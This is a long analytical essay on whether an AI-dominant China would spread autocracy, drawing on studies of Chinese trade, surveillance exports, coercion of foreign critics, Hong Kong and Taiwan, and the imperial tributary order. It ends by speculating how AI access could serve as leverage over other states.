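The logic of win-win is the claim that development removes conflicts between states. Lim and Ikenberry explain it with game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose a state gets 3 if both sides cooperate, 5 if it alone cheats, 0 if only the other side cheats, and 1 if both cheat, so it will cheat. If China adds trade worth 3 whenever the state cooperates, cooperating brings 6 if the other side cooperates and 3 if it cheats, while cheating still brings 5 or 1. The state now does better by cooperating in either case, so no court or treaty is needed to enforce the deal.

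Enriching the few people who make a country's decisions is faster and cheaper than making the whole country richer, which takes decades and often fails. Selectorate theory suggests that this works best where a ruler depends on few supporters. Lim and Ikenberry cite research finding that Chinese infrastructure finance favours more corrupt and less democratic countries. In Sri Lanka, Chinese loans paid for a port, an airport and a cricket stadium, which helped the country's rulers politically but earned poor returns. The terms of such loans are usually secret, so citizens cannot easily object to them. Over time, governments that don't have to answer to voters should find it easier to do business with China, and the business should help them stay in office.

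#### Partnerships

The logic of partnerships replaces binding rules and impartial courts with informal talks between the states concerned. This removes the rules that would protect any weak country, democratic or not, from a strong one, so the stronger side can usually get its way when interests clash. The Philippines took its dispute with China over the South China Sea to an international tribunal in 2013. While the case was under way, China tightened its control of the area, mainly by building artificial islands. When the Philippines won in 2016, China declared the ruling "null and void", and it later authorised its coast guard to use force against foreign ships in waters it claims.

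Most of Lim and Ikenberry's claims about other countries' regimes depend on the win-win logic, because the other two logics mainly concern relations between states. They present these claims as speculation about the long run, and their own cases are mixed. Beijing has supported a friendly government in Cambodia for decades, but Sri Lankan voters removed a friendly government partly because it was too close to China. American companies and banks have also enriched dictators, for example through the Iranian oil agreement of 1954. If Lim and Ikenberry are right, the Chinese version differs in having few rules or institutions that counteract this support for autocrats.

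### From arming rebels to backing incumbents

Mao's government did try to spread revolution. Besides the rebels in Burma, it supported communist insurgents in Thailand and Malaya. A radio station in southern China broadcast revolutionary propaganda to Malaya. In 1978 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, told Deng Xiaoping that such broadcasts made China's neighbours distrust it. Deng wanted trade with them and their help against Vietnam, and the station closed in 1981.

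China exported revolution when it was poor and isolated and stopped as it began to grow rich, which counts against a simple link between power and ambition. But Deng stopped partly because China needed its neighbours' goodwill, and a dominant China would need it much less.

Since then, Beijing has generally dealt with whoever is in power. *China's rise is not making the world more authoritarian* (Bader, 2016) describes how Chinese leaders welcomed Uzbekistan's president with a 21-gun salute just after his troops had massacred protesters at Andijan in 2005, and how a Chinese ship set out with arms for Zimbabwe just after the disputed election of 2008. Bader argues that non-interference favours such rulers because aid and investment go to the incumbent, who can claim the credit. The opposition might still win a fair election, but where the government already controls the courts and the media,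 Chinese support adds to its advantage.

Sharing a political system does not guarantee good relations. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, although communist parties governed both countries. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that Beijing has gained political leverage over foreign elites "no matter who is in power". The Endowment is an American foundation that supports democracy abroad, so it has no obvious reason to play down China's hostility to democracy.

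Central Asia is a harder test, because it borders China and Beijing fears unrest there. *China's Impact on Democracy and Human Rights in Central Asia* (Peyrouse 2022) finds that Beijing wants to prevent any upheaval that the West might start by promoting democracy. According to Bader, after the colour revolutions of the early 2000s, China restricted foreign-linked organisations at home and helped turn the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, into a defence against anti-regime activity. These measures are fairly clearly democracy prevention, since they aim to stop popular revolts before they begin.

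Giulia Sciorati of the London School of Economics compares how China responded to two later uprisings in the region in *Conceptualising autocracy promotion as commercialisation* (2025). Sciorati argues that Beijing markets autocratic practices much as a company markets a product, by adapting the message to the customer. A summary in Asia Times describes the two cases:

- In Kyrgyzstan in 2020, protesters rejected the result of a parliamentary election. Chinese officials called for dialogue and warned that turmoil would hold back development, which implied that elections bring chaos. Sciorati calls this a defensive logic.
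- In Kazakhstan in 2022, protests over fuel prices became nationwide unrest, and the government's response left hundreds of people dead. Beijing praised the president's firmness and repeated his claim that terrorists trained abroad were responsible. Sciorati calls this an affirmative logic, because it presents autocracy as the guarantor of order.

Both countries became more repressive afterwards, but Chinese officials' speeches are a weak explanation. The rulers had strong reasons of their own, and Kazakhstan was already an autocracy. We can learn more from these cases about what Beijing wants. It did not rescue Kyrgyzstan's president, who resigned, and it quickly recognised the nationalist who replaced him. It publicly called for stability and did not recommend a party-state. But the new president concentrated power, so Beijing did not have to decide how to treat an uprising that led to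 a stronger democracy.

### Trade and the survival of autocrats

Bader's earlier results on partner choice supported the idea that China gains more from dealing with autocracies. Bader later tested statistically whether ties with China keep autocrats in office. These tests cover the period from the end of the Cold War to 2008 and compare several kinds of contact with China: state visits, dependence on trade, arms sales, and two proxies for aid and investment.

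Autocratic leaders and regimes lasted longer when a larger share of their country's exports went to China, and neither oil producers nor African countries alone accounted for this result. State visits, arms and the other ties to China had no significant effect. None of the ties, including trade, helped elected leaders stay in office.

This pattern fits Lim and Ikenberry's account better than deliberate autocracy promotion. If Beijing were trying to keep autocrats in power, one would expect the effect to appear in arms sales and official visits, which governments control most directly. Exports to China depend largely on what Chinese companies want to buy. An autocrat can use the income to reward supporters, whereas an elected leader has less freedom to do so and may face a term limit.

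The tests have limits. An autocrat who looks secure may attract more trade, so survival may partly explain the exports. The data also end before Xi came to power, the Belt and Road Initiative began, and China became the largest official lender to poorer countries. Bader's results give good reason to doubt that Chinese support was propping up dictators everywhere in 2008, but they are weak evidence of how much it could do now.

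### Surveillance exports and chatbots

AI gives autocrats something more useful than income. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them, more than companies from any other country, and American companies made 215. Among the 100 largest economies, the buyers differed:

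| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Richer countries buy more technology of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues compared sales of surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies and adjusted for income and distance. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American sales showed no such difference. Chinese aid did not explain the gap in purchases from China, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy.

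Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest, which is large but not extreme, was associated with an increase of about 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a deal that year, though the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Unrest did not increase their purchases of other advanced technologies from China or of surveillance AI from the United States, and mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI from China when they had unrest. This suggests that the buyers wanted the technology for political control.

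It is less certain whether Chinese AI helped these regimes stay in power. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese AI during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. These numbers are small, and if six transitions fell at random among 44 countries, the heavy buyers would have at most one about 11% of the time. Buyers of Chinese AI also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest and weakened their electoral institutions, so the AI may have been one part of a crackdown that would have happened anyway. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge this, and found a similar though noisier decline in electoral institutions where such regimes bought American surveillance AI during unrest.

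Beraja and colleagues do not establish that Beijing directed the sales, and they say their data cannot test whether it subsidised them for reasons of foreign policy. They offer another explanation, in which Chinese police forces bought facial recognition to suppress unrest and gave companies access to enormous amounts of camera footage. The companies used the footage to improve their products, and those that won police contracts became more likely to export. The Chinese government could therefore have created a product that foreign autocrats wanted even if it had no interest in their regimes.

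Local politics still determine how buyers use Chinese surveillance technology. Ecuador began installing a Chinese-built monitoring system in 2011. Weiss reports that the government that took office in 2017 promised to reverse some of its predecessor's autocratic policies and investigated alleged abuses of the system. More capable AI would make such a reversal harder if it let a government identify its opponents and keep them from winning office.

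Chatbots could spread the Party's positions abroad more directly, because they reach citizens without going through their government. Chinese rules require public chatbots in China to reflect "core socialist values". A company that trains one model for all its customers may therefore give a student in Nigeria a chatbot that will not discuss Tiananmen. Foreign developers can retrain open-weight models to remove some of this censorship, though many will not bother. But censoring Tiananmen protects the Party's reputation without persuading the student that Nigeria should have a single party, so censorship in these models would not show that they export the Chinese system.

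### Silencing critics abroad

Beijing interferes most persistently with what foreigners say about China. In 2018 the Chinese government insisted that American Airlines, Delta and United remove references to Taiwan from their websites. The airlines complied because they wanted to keep flying to China, even though US policy had not changed and no American had lost a legal right.

Companies can therefore restrict speech on Beijing's behalf without help from their government. A dominant China could tell South Korean companies not to advertise in newspapers that mocked Chinese leaders. South Korea's press would then be less free, even if the country had no censor, passed no new law and continued to hold elections.

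Governments sometimes comply as well. In late April 2026, Zambia stopped RightsCon, a digital rights conference that expected more than 2,600 participants, about a week before it was due to start. Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) reports that an official at Zambia's technology ministry told the organisers that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese participants were coming. The organisers later heard informally that the conference could go ahead if they moderated certain topics and excluded some groups, including the Taiwanese participants, and they refused. Tech Policy Press' *RightsCon Canceled After Zambia Requires Full Alignment With National Values* cites a Zambian news site's report that the Chinese government had donated the venue. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (Satter, 2026).

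If the organisers' account is right, Beijing got what it wanted without caring who governed Zambia. Zambia's government already had the power to stop a conference, but a South Korean president would need new censorship powers to silence a newspaper.

Larger democracies have resisted. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China put steep tariffs or other restrictions on Australian exports including coal, beef and wine, and demanded that the Australian government restrain domestic voices that Beijing considered unfriendly. Australia refused and gradually found other customers, although companies from other democracies took some of its lost sales in China. Beijing spared Australia's largest export, iron ore, which Chinese steel mills could not easily replace.

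South Korea lost more when it agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system. China cut back group tours to South Korea and forced Lotte, the Korean company that had provided land for the system, to close most of its supermarkets in China. In 2017 South Korea said it would not add more missile batteries, but it kept the one it had. South Koreans elected a new president during the dispute, and China waited to see what he would do.

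These cases support Weiss's view that Beijing isn't trying to export its system, because it asked for silence or a change of foreign policy and did not try to end elections. Beckley and Brands could reply that Beijing could not have ended elections in Australia even if it had wanted to. In both disputes, Beijing was limited because it needed something from the other side or because the other side had powerful friends. A dominant China would have much less reason to exempt iron ore from its trade restrictions.

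### Hong Kong and Taiwan

Beijing has ended competitive elections in Hong Kong, where it had the power to do so. In November 2019, after months of protest, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the city's 18 district councils. Beijing then imposed a security law in 2020 and new election rules in 2021. The new rules cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from half of the total to 20 out of 90, and a committee now screens every candidate.

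Beijing changed the institutions through which its opponents in Hong Kong could win power, and some of the city's democrats are in prison, but it left alone most of the institutions that made money. Hong Kong still has its own currency, its own courts and a capitalist economy with low taxes. This looks more like democracy prevention than exporting the mainland's system.

Taiwan might expect similar treatment or worse. Beijing long offered Taiwan the formula it had used for Hong Kong, a separate system under Chinese sovereignty. Earlier policy papers promised that China would not send troops or administrators to the island after unification, but the 2022 paper left out that promise.

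Whether these cases are evidence of how Beijing would treat foreign countries depends on why it cares about the two places. The reason may be sovereignty, since Beijing regards both as parts of China, or it may be ideology. Beckley and Brands argue that Taiwan threatens the Party because a prosperous Chinese democracy disproves the claim that Chinese culture and democracy are incompatible. If ideology is the main reason, other successful democracies near China have cause to worry, though perhaps less than Taiwan does.

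Sovereignty is probably the main reason Beijing wants control of Taiwan. Beijing shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, when Taiwan was a dictatorship, and claimed Taiwan itself throughout the decades before it became a democracy. Democracy may have made the problem more urgent for Beijing, because Taiwanese voters can reject unification.

Mongolia has been a democracy since the early 1990s, although it borders China, sells most of its exports there and was once ruled by the Qing empire. When the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, visited in 2016, China suspended talks on a loan and imposed new charges on Mongolian goods, and the Mongolian government soon said that it would not invite him again. Beijing used its leverage to control whom Mongolians could receive, but did not ask them to give up elections. Russia's presence on Mongolia's other border may have restrained Beijing, and few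 people in China compare their lives with those of Mongolians. South Korea is richer and more visible to Chinese citizens, so it would be a more tempting target for a Party that feared its citizens would see a neighboring democracy as an example to follow.

Hong Kong and Taiwan are therefore strong evidence about places that Beijing considers Chinese, but weak evidence about the rest of the world. They do rule out the idea that Beijing avoids remaking political institutions because it finds this distasteful or too difficult.

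### If China had no rival

The accounts disagree more about what a dominant China would do than about what China does now. Weiss attributes much of the Party's hostility to the liberal order to fear of foreign pressure and subversion. If no foreign state could threaten it, Beijing would have less reason to support a dictator in Zimbabwe or worry about an uprising in Kyrgyzstan. It would still act on matters that affect its standing at home, so Taiwan would probably lose its independence and foreign critics would face more pressure.

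But Weiss's account also implies that Beijing would lose some restraints. It now has to weigh its wish to punish insults against its need for foreign markets and technology. Similarly, fear of sanctions has limited its support for Russia. Weiss finds that the Chinese public is quite hawkish, and that the Party looks weak if it does not respond firmly to foreign provocations. If citizens knew that no country could resist China, they might see less excuse for compromise. A dominant China might therefore care less whether South Korea was a democracy and react more harshly to what South Koreans said.

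Beckley and Brands give two sources of the Party's insecurity, which lead to different predictions. The first is that the Party rules without free consent, which dominance would not change. If this drives democracy prevention, Beijing would continue it with fewer obstacles and might extend it to democracies it cannot reach now. The second is that a powerful democracy leads the world and sets its norms. That threat would largely disappear if the United States could no longer resist China. Beckley and Brands lean towards the first, since they write that a deeply authoritarian state can never feel secure. If they are right, South Korean democracy would be in serious danger. Beijing could block unwelcome candidates or keep the country's politics in disorder without founding a Korean branch of the Party.

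Not all of Lim and Ikenberry's logics would still hold either. Beijing offers trade and investment partly because weaker states could otherwise turn to the United States. Without that alternative, Beijing could offer less and threaten more, and it would have less reason to enrich foreign elites. But the logic of partnerships would apply more strongly, because no court or ally could help a weaker state in a dispute. Lim and Ikenberry ask whether a China that became the sole dominant power in its region might turn to a "more intrusive and prescriptive form of hegemony". Their model doesn't cover that case, because it describes a China that still has to attract followers.

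## A tributary order or a sphere of influence

China has dominated its region before. Under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and for most of the Qing (1644–1912), it was far larger and richer than any of its neighbours. Its emperors claimed authority over all under heaven, but they left Korea and the Ryukyu Islands to their own kings and governed Vietnam for only about 20 years. People who expect a dominant China to settle for deference can cite this record. Historians disagree about how peaceful the period was and what kept the peace. Both questions matter here because AI would remove some of the old limits on Chinese power and leave others in place.

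### How tribute worked

When a new king came to power in Korea, Vietnam or the Ryukyus, he asked the Chinese emperor to recognise him. The emperor replied with a document and a seal naming him king, a procedure called investiture. In *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) explain that the king accepted a lower rank than the emperor's, and the emperor accepted that the king was the legitimate ruler of a separate country. Recognition also helped a king against rivals at home.

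Kings then sent regular missions to the Chinese capital, where envoys bowed to the emperor, presented local goods and received gifts in return. Vietnam sent 74 missions under the Ming, or one every 3.7 years, and 42 between 1644 and 1839. A mission could include hundreds of people, who spent months on the road and about six months in Beijing, where they did business, exchanged news and met other scholars. Higher-ranked countries could send missions more often and got better trading privileges. Korea usually sent several a year, while the Ming told Japan to send one every ten years.

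Some rulers sent tribute only in order to trade. The Ming allowed trade only through tribute missions, so in 1401 the Japanese shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu signed a letter as "subject, the king of Japan". *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (Hui, 2017) reports that generations of the Japanese elite denounced him for it.

Tributary kings collected their own taxes, appointed their own officials and fought their own wars, and the emperor did not insist on controlling their other foreign ties. In 1609 the Japanese domain of Satsuma conquered the Ryukyus but kept the king in place so he could keep trading with China. When Chinese envoys visited, Satsuma's officials hid. The kingdom was subject to both China and Satsuma for more than 250 years, which a power guarding a sphere of influence would hardly have tolerated.

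The Chinese court sometimes protected its vassals. It sent them diplomatic and military help, though they never formed an alliance around China (Chen 2019). When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the Ming fought for Korea, at a cost of about two years of national income by an estimate Hui cites. But nobody rescued the Ryukyus in 1609, and when Japan annexed them in 1879, the Qing only protested.

### Whether it was a system

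This description makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. *The Tenacious Tributary System* (Perdue, 2015) argues that no systematic tributary system existed, only varied relationships involving trade, military force, diplomacy and ritual. China's neighbours did not accept the emperor's account of what the rituals meant. Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when they wrote to Beijing and emperors at home. Korea's court paid tribute to the Qing while privately holding ceremonies for the Ming emperors whom the Qing had replaced.

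Other historians share Perdue's doubts. Smith (2013), in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System*, lists several influential historians who reject the term because John K. Fairbank, the American scholar who made it famous, overgeneralised from it. Smith thinks that in rejecting it they have ignored much of Fairbank's valuable research. Korea may also be a misleading model, since it was unusually close to the Ming. Cha (2011), in *Was Joseon a Model or an Exception?*, questions treating it as typical. The Mongols and Tibetans followed quite different rules in their dealings with other powers, according to *The Strange Journey of the Tributary System*.

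A future Chinese government could revive the tributary order if it was once a system with settled rules. The precedent is much weaker if there were only separate bargains, each shaped by what the emperor wanted and what the neighbour could refuse. It would then show that Chinese rulers have sometimes been content with deference, but we could not use it to predict when they would be again.

### The case for a long peace

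David Kang, who co-wrote the 2025 article on Beijing's present aims, has made the best-known argument that tribute kept the peace. In *East Asia before the West*, he counts only two large wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: the Ming invasion of Vietnam and Japan's invasion of Korea in the 1590s. European states fought each other far more often in the same period.

Weak states normally have good reason to fear a strong neighbour, because it can break its promises to them. They therefore arm themselves or look for allies, and the strong state may attack before they succeed. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, argue that East Asian states avoided this pattern because they shared a Confucian view of the world in which China's higher rank was legitimate. On this account, a gap in power does not make a hierarchy stable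 unless the weaker states also accept their rank.

Vietnam is a good test of the argument because many Vietnamese now remember their history as one long struggle against China. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues coded 279 violent incidents between 1365 and 1789 from a Vietnamese court history. Almost 69% were internal. Interstate war occurred in 39 of the 424 years by their table (their text gives 27), and most of the entries concern the Ming occupation. Revolts occurred in 56 years and struggles over the throne in 64. They found almost no sign that Vietnam fortified itself or sought allies against China. Champa, the southern neighbour that might have been such an ally, asked China for help against Vietnam.

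These numbers are good evidence that Vietnamese rulers usually worried more about their own subjects than about China, but weaker evidence that tribute was the reason. Vietnam was a tributary throughout the period, so the data include no years without the hierarchy for comparison, as Kang, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Counting incidents also gives a local mutiny the same weight as a battle against an invading army.

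Hui also disputes the number of wars. The Qing sent an army into Vietnam in 1788, which makes three. Kang also leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1637 because the Manchus were not yet a Confucian state, though by 1644 they ruled China. Including these gives five wars in 473 years, which is still peaceful by European standards. But the Manchus invaded in 1637 to make Korea recognise their ruler as emperor instead of the Ming emperor. Korea's king surrendered and sent two of his sons to the Manchus as hostages. He kept his throne and could go on governing Korea, but he could not choose which emperor to defer to.

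### Force in the hands of strong emperors

Other scholars think China behaved much like any other great power. The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang argues that Chinese dynasties went on the offensive when strong and turned to defence when weak. According to a review of his book *Harmony and War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, its main conclusion is that Confucian pacifism does not explain Chinese security policy. The Ming fit the pattern well. The Yongle emperor, who reigned from 1402 to 1424, personally led five campaigns into Mongolia. After the Mongols captured one of his successors in 1449, the dynasty gradually retreated behind what became the Great Wall.

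*Cultural Realism* (Johnston, 2020), first published in 1995, reaches a similar conclusion. It compares China's ancient military texts with Ming policy towards the Mongols, and finds a tradition that treats conflict as a constant feature of politics and force as an effective way to deal with it. Wang thinks power itself produces this behaviour, whereas Johnston thinks ideas do. If Wang is right, a China that gained overwhelming power through AI should become more aggressive whatever its leaders now believe. Johnston's account leaves more room for change, since leaders can learn other ideas, but the ideas they have inherited favour using force when the odds are good.

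Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, also rejects the claim that China is uniquely peaceful, citing a count by China's Academy of Military Sciences of 3,790 wars in Chinese history. But Stevens finds a preference for striking first with overwhelming force, punishing the enemy and then withdrawing. China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam, which lasted about a month, is a modern example. A state that fights this way can intimidate its neighbours without wanting to govern them.

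#### Vietnam, 1407–1427

The first Ming emperor left his descendants a list of 15 countries they were not to invade, including Vietnam. Within a decade of his death, his son, the Yongle emperor, invaded Vietnam.

In 1400, a minister named Hồ Quý Ly overthrew Vietnam's Trần dynasty. A man who claimed to belong to the royal family asked China for help, and the Yongle emperor sent him home with an escort to take the throne. Vietnamese troops ambushed the party just over the border. Yongle was enraged, asked what armies were for if not to punish such people, and sent 215,000 men. They won quickly, and Yongle made Vietnam a Chinese province instead of restoring the Trần.

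Kang, Nguyen and colleagues call the occupation an anomaly and stress that it started with a Vietnamese request. That request does not explain why the army stayed. Chinese officials opened Confucian schools, and Yongle ordered his army to destroy Vietnamese books. Rebellions followed, and a landowner named Lê Lợi led the one that succeeded. In 1427 he destroyed a relief army of about 100,000 at the Chi Lăng pass, and a new emperor decided to give up the province. According to Hui, 86,000 troops withdrew.

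Lê Lợi then immediately offered tribute, and in 1431 the Ming recognised him. In 1788 the Qing sent troops to restore a king they had invested. A rebel leader, Nguyễn Huệ, routed them, apologised and sent tribute, and the Qing recognised him instead. Both courts could accept a man who had beaten them in battle, as long as he acknowledged their higher rank.

#### Sri Lanka, 1411

Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven voyages through South East Asia and the Indian Ocean, with fleets that could carry more than 27,000 people. He did not found colonies, but he brought enough soldiers to make refusing tribute risky. Chinese officials today describe the voyages as missions of friendship.

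Zheng He used force in Sri Lanka. According to Ming records, a local ruler named Alakeshvara lured him inland and sent troops to plunder his ships. Zheng He marched on the capital with about 2,000 men, captured Alakeshvara and his family, and took them to China. The Yongle emperor released Alakeshvara but ordered officials to choose a worthier member of the family as king, and sent an envoy to invest him. The records come only from the winning side, so it is hard to know who provoked whom.

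Choosing Sri Lanka's king went well beyond a tributary order as defined here. China removed a defiant ruler and asked the next one for tribute, but it left no garrison and did not change the island's form of government.

#### The Dzungars, 1755–1759

The Dzungars were western Mongols who had built a powerful state in what is now northern Xinjiang. They had fought the Qing on and off since 1690 and competed with them for influence over Tibet and the other Mongols. In 1755, while the Dzungars were fighting among themselves, the Qianlong emperor's armies took their country against little resistance.

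Qianlong at first planned to divide the Dzungars among four khans, each under Qing supervision. But Amursana, a Dzungar noble who had helped the invaders and wanted to rule all four groups, rebelled. Qianlong then ordered his generals to kill the able-bodied men. The Dzungars had numbered perhaps 600,000. The 19th-century Chinese historian Wei Yuan estimated that Qing troops killed 30% of them, smallpox killed 40%, and 20% fled to Russia or the Kazakhs. The Qing resettled the land with other peoples, and it is still part of China.

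### Who was left alone

No single explanation fits all these cases.

| Society | Shared Confucian institutions | Danger to the dynasty | Difficulty of conquering and holding it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes | Low, once it had submitted | High | Kept its king |
| Vietnam | Yes | Low | High | Annexed, then kept its king |
| Ryukyus | Partly | None | Fairly low, but overseas | Kept its king |
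| Yunnan | Partly | Some, as a Mongol base | Moderate | Annexed and settled |
| Dzungars | No | High | High until they split | Destroyed |

Kang's explanation is shared culture. It accounts for Korea and the Dzungars, but Vietnam was already Confucian when Yongle annexed it.

Hui attributes the survival of Vietnam and Korea as independent states to their capacity to resist. Chinese dynasties invaded them repeatedly over some 2,000 years, and each learned that they were too hard to hold. The Sui dynasty collapsed in the seventh century amid revolts that its Korean campaigns had helped to cause. Hui compares Vietnam with neighbouring Yunnan, which had been an independent kingdom for centuries until the Mongols conquered it in 1253. The Ming took it from the Mongols in the 1380s. No local dynasty could drive the Ming out, so the Ming replaced native chiefs with Chinese officials and sent in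 settlers until the locals were a minority. Hui thinks Confucian institutions helped to keep the peace by giving Vietnam and Korea bureaucracies that could raise armies.

Kang replies that if China had wanted Vietnam but lacked the strength to take it, its officials would have debated this, and the records contain no such debates after the withdrawal. Hui answers that the emperor who gave up the province cited earlier dynasties' failures there. Hui's evidence seems enough to show that the difficulty of holding Vietnam mattered, but difficulty doesn't explain why the Ming never tried to take the Ryukyus. They had the ships to do it, and probably held back because the islands posed no danger and their rulers were eager to send tribute.

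Danger and defiance are better explanations than culture or cost for how imperial China treated its neighbors. The Qing destroyed the Dzungars, who could compete with them for the loyalty of their other subjects. Yongle attacked rulers who he thought had insulted or deceived him. China mostly let harmless, deferential states govern themselves, and it gave states that were hard to hold a second chance to show deference. An AI-dominant China would face far less danger and far lower costs. Few countries would threaten it as the Dzungars threatened the Qing, though a rich democracy whose freedoms Chinese citizens admired could also compete for their loyalty. Vietnam's ability to make an occupier give up, which once protected it, would largely disappear.

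### Modern revivals

In *On China* (2011), the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger called American exceptionalism missionary, because Americans believe they have a duty to spread their values across the world. He called China's exceptionalism cultural. China, he wrote, does not try to convert others or claim that its institutions suit them, but it used to rank other countries by how closely they resembled it. This account fits China's treatment of Korea quite well. It fits Yunnan and occupied Vietnam badly, because Chinese officials governed those places and tried to make the people there more Chinese.

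Two Chinese thinkers have turned the imperial tradition into proposals for world order. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang starts from *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". He argues that international politics fails because it begins with separate states, each pursuing its own interest. He would begin instead with the world as a whole, which would have no outsiders and so no foreign enemies. As Stevens summarises it, Zhao's world government would run universal institutions and laws and have stronger armed forces than any state beneath it.

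Zhao warns that global networks of finance, technology and media are gaining a new kind of power, because people come to depend on their services and then have to obey the networks. This warning is directly relevant to AI. A new tianxia would put these networks under common control. But Zhao does not convincingly explain how to build a world government that belongs to everyone before one state builds its own. If that state also supplied the technology, it would have the power that Zhao fears.

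Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, keeps states and asks what kind of leader they should have. Drawing on the ancient philosopher Xunzi, Yan distinguishes three kinds of leading power:

- Humane authority leads by moral example, and others follow willingly.
- Hegemony seeks domination with little regard for morality. Stevens reports that Yan puts the American-led order here.
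- Tyranny relies only on military force and stratagems.

Yan wants China to aim for humane authority and accepts that it would still need hard power. The theory is clearest about countries that choose to follow China. It gives much less guidance about a democracy that declines to, which is the case that matters most for judging a dominant China.

*A New World Disorder?* (Leonard, 2026) finds that most of Beijing's foreign policy experts expect decades of turmoil and want China to survive it. They are less interested in designing a world order, and they do not want to preserve the present one or replace the United States as global policeman. Yuan Peng, who used to run a think tank close to China's Ministry of State Security, popularised the phrase "great changes unseen in a century", which had appeared in around 40,000 Chinese articles by the end of 2022. Chu Shulong of Tsinghua counts only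 33 countries in the Western bloc and 167 that refuse to join it, and Beijing courts those 167 by promising to protect their sovereignty. Wang Jisi of Peking University says that China puts forward abstract principles because no country will oppose them.

Leonard's experts are planning for a world in which the United States remains dangerous. It is hard to tell whether their modest aims are what they want or just what they think China can get. For example, Wang Honggang, another of the experts, tells China to concentrate on reforms at home in the work that Leonard describes. But in writing that the China analyst Nadège Rolland quotes, Wang also recommends "subtly leading other countries" to adopt China's view of human rights, and helping poorer states to prevent popular uprisings.

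### A partial, loose and malleable hegemony

Rolland has made the most careful attempt to work out what Chinese elites want instead of the present order. Rolland (2020), in *China's Vision for a New World Order*, a study for the National Bureau of Asian Research, draws on official statements, scholarly writing and private conversations with Chinese experts. Rolland concludes that they have in mind a "partial, loose, and malleable hegemony":

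- It is partial because China would lead a large part of the world, mainly developing countries, and not all of it.
- It is loose because China would not directly control foreign territories or governments.
- It is malleable because membership would not depend on geography, culture or ideology. Democracies could belong, provided they respected Beijing's authority and interests.

*A World Order Modeled by China* (Rolland, 2020), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, calls the idea a modern version of the tributary order and says that Beijing does not want replicas of itself elsewhere. The study is more cautious and treats a full return of the old order as far-fetched. Rolland also sees a large difference in spirit. The Party's view of power is Leninist, so it would not be satisfied with ceremonies and would use penetration and subversion to get what it wanted.

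Democracies could therefore belong to this order, but not comfortably. Rolland's October 2020 brief, also called *China's Vision for a New World Order*, reports that Beijing would prefer member states to suppress liberal democratic values and would encourage them to follow its practice in law, education, media and technical standards. A country could still hold elections under these conditions, but they would become less meaningful over time.

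The brief also warns that a partial order could be a step towards full hegemony "if China's material circumstances permit and no countervailing power emerges". Dominance through AI would meet both conditions. Chinese elites do not now envisage military force as their main tool, but Rolland expects it to become an option as China's power within its sphere goes unchallenged.

Rolland acknowledges that this account is uncertain, because outsiders cannot read the leadership's internal documents, Chinese scholars censor themselves, and it is hard to tell whose views are influential. The study describes what people around the leadership were discussing in 2019. It is better evidence of their preference for a loose order than of how they would behave if a tighter one became easy to establish.

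### A tributary order built on AI

The following account of an order based on AI is an inference from the old arrangement and from how AI works. Neither Rolland nor the Chinese thinkers above describe such an order.

Suppose China had AI systems far better than anyone else's. Every government would want them for its hospitals, factories, schools and armed forces. Beijing could offer access to the models, the computing power to run them, and protection against cyberattacks and hostile neighbours. In return it would ask for deference on its core interests. A state that accepted would recognise Beijing's claim to Taiwan, host no foreign troops that Beijing objected to, and keep its officials from criticising the Party. Access could come in grades, as trading privileges did under the tributary system, with the newest models going to the most reliable partners.

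Rolland observes that the benefits of belonging to a Chinese order would both give countries a reason to stay and give China leverage to force compliance. AI suits both purposes unusually well. When China restricted imports of Australian coal and wine, Australia could look for other customers, but a country cut off from Chinese AI would have no equally good supplier to turn to. If the best models ran in Chinese data centres, Beijing could slow them down for a single ministry or company and restore them within hours. It would rarely need to, because a country that relied on Chinese systems to run its power grid and tax office would consider that risk before voting at the United Nations.

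China's old tributary order was loose partly because the court couldn't watch its vassals closely. Satsuma's officials could hide from Chinese envoys because a mission came once in a reign and saw what its hosts showed it. A Vietnamese ruler could call himself emperor because nobody in Beijing was monitoring him. Control over access to AI would also remove that limit, because a company or government that supplies a country's AI can see much of what its officials write, plan and worry about. If China were the supplier, it would know which ministers were loyal and which were looking for a way out.

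It might not work so smoothly. China's best models are now open-weight, and Beijing cannot take back a model that others have already downloaded. It would have to stop releasing its best models openly, or rely on controlling chips and updates. Other countries might also accept weaker AI to stay independent, especially if several pooled their computing power. Beijing's leverage would depend on how far behind they fell. A country could probably stay independent with models six months old, but not with defences that were useless against Chinese cyberattacks.

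### What a weaker democracy would keep and lose

In such an order, South Korea would keep its elections and courts, and it would still control its taxes and schools. It might also grow richer, since access to better AI is worth far more than the gifts that Korean envoys used to bring home.

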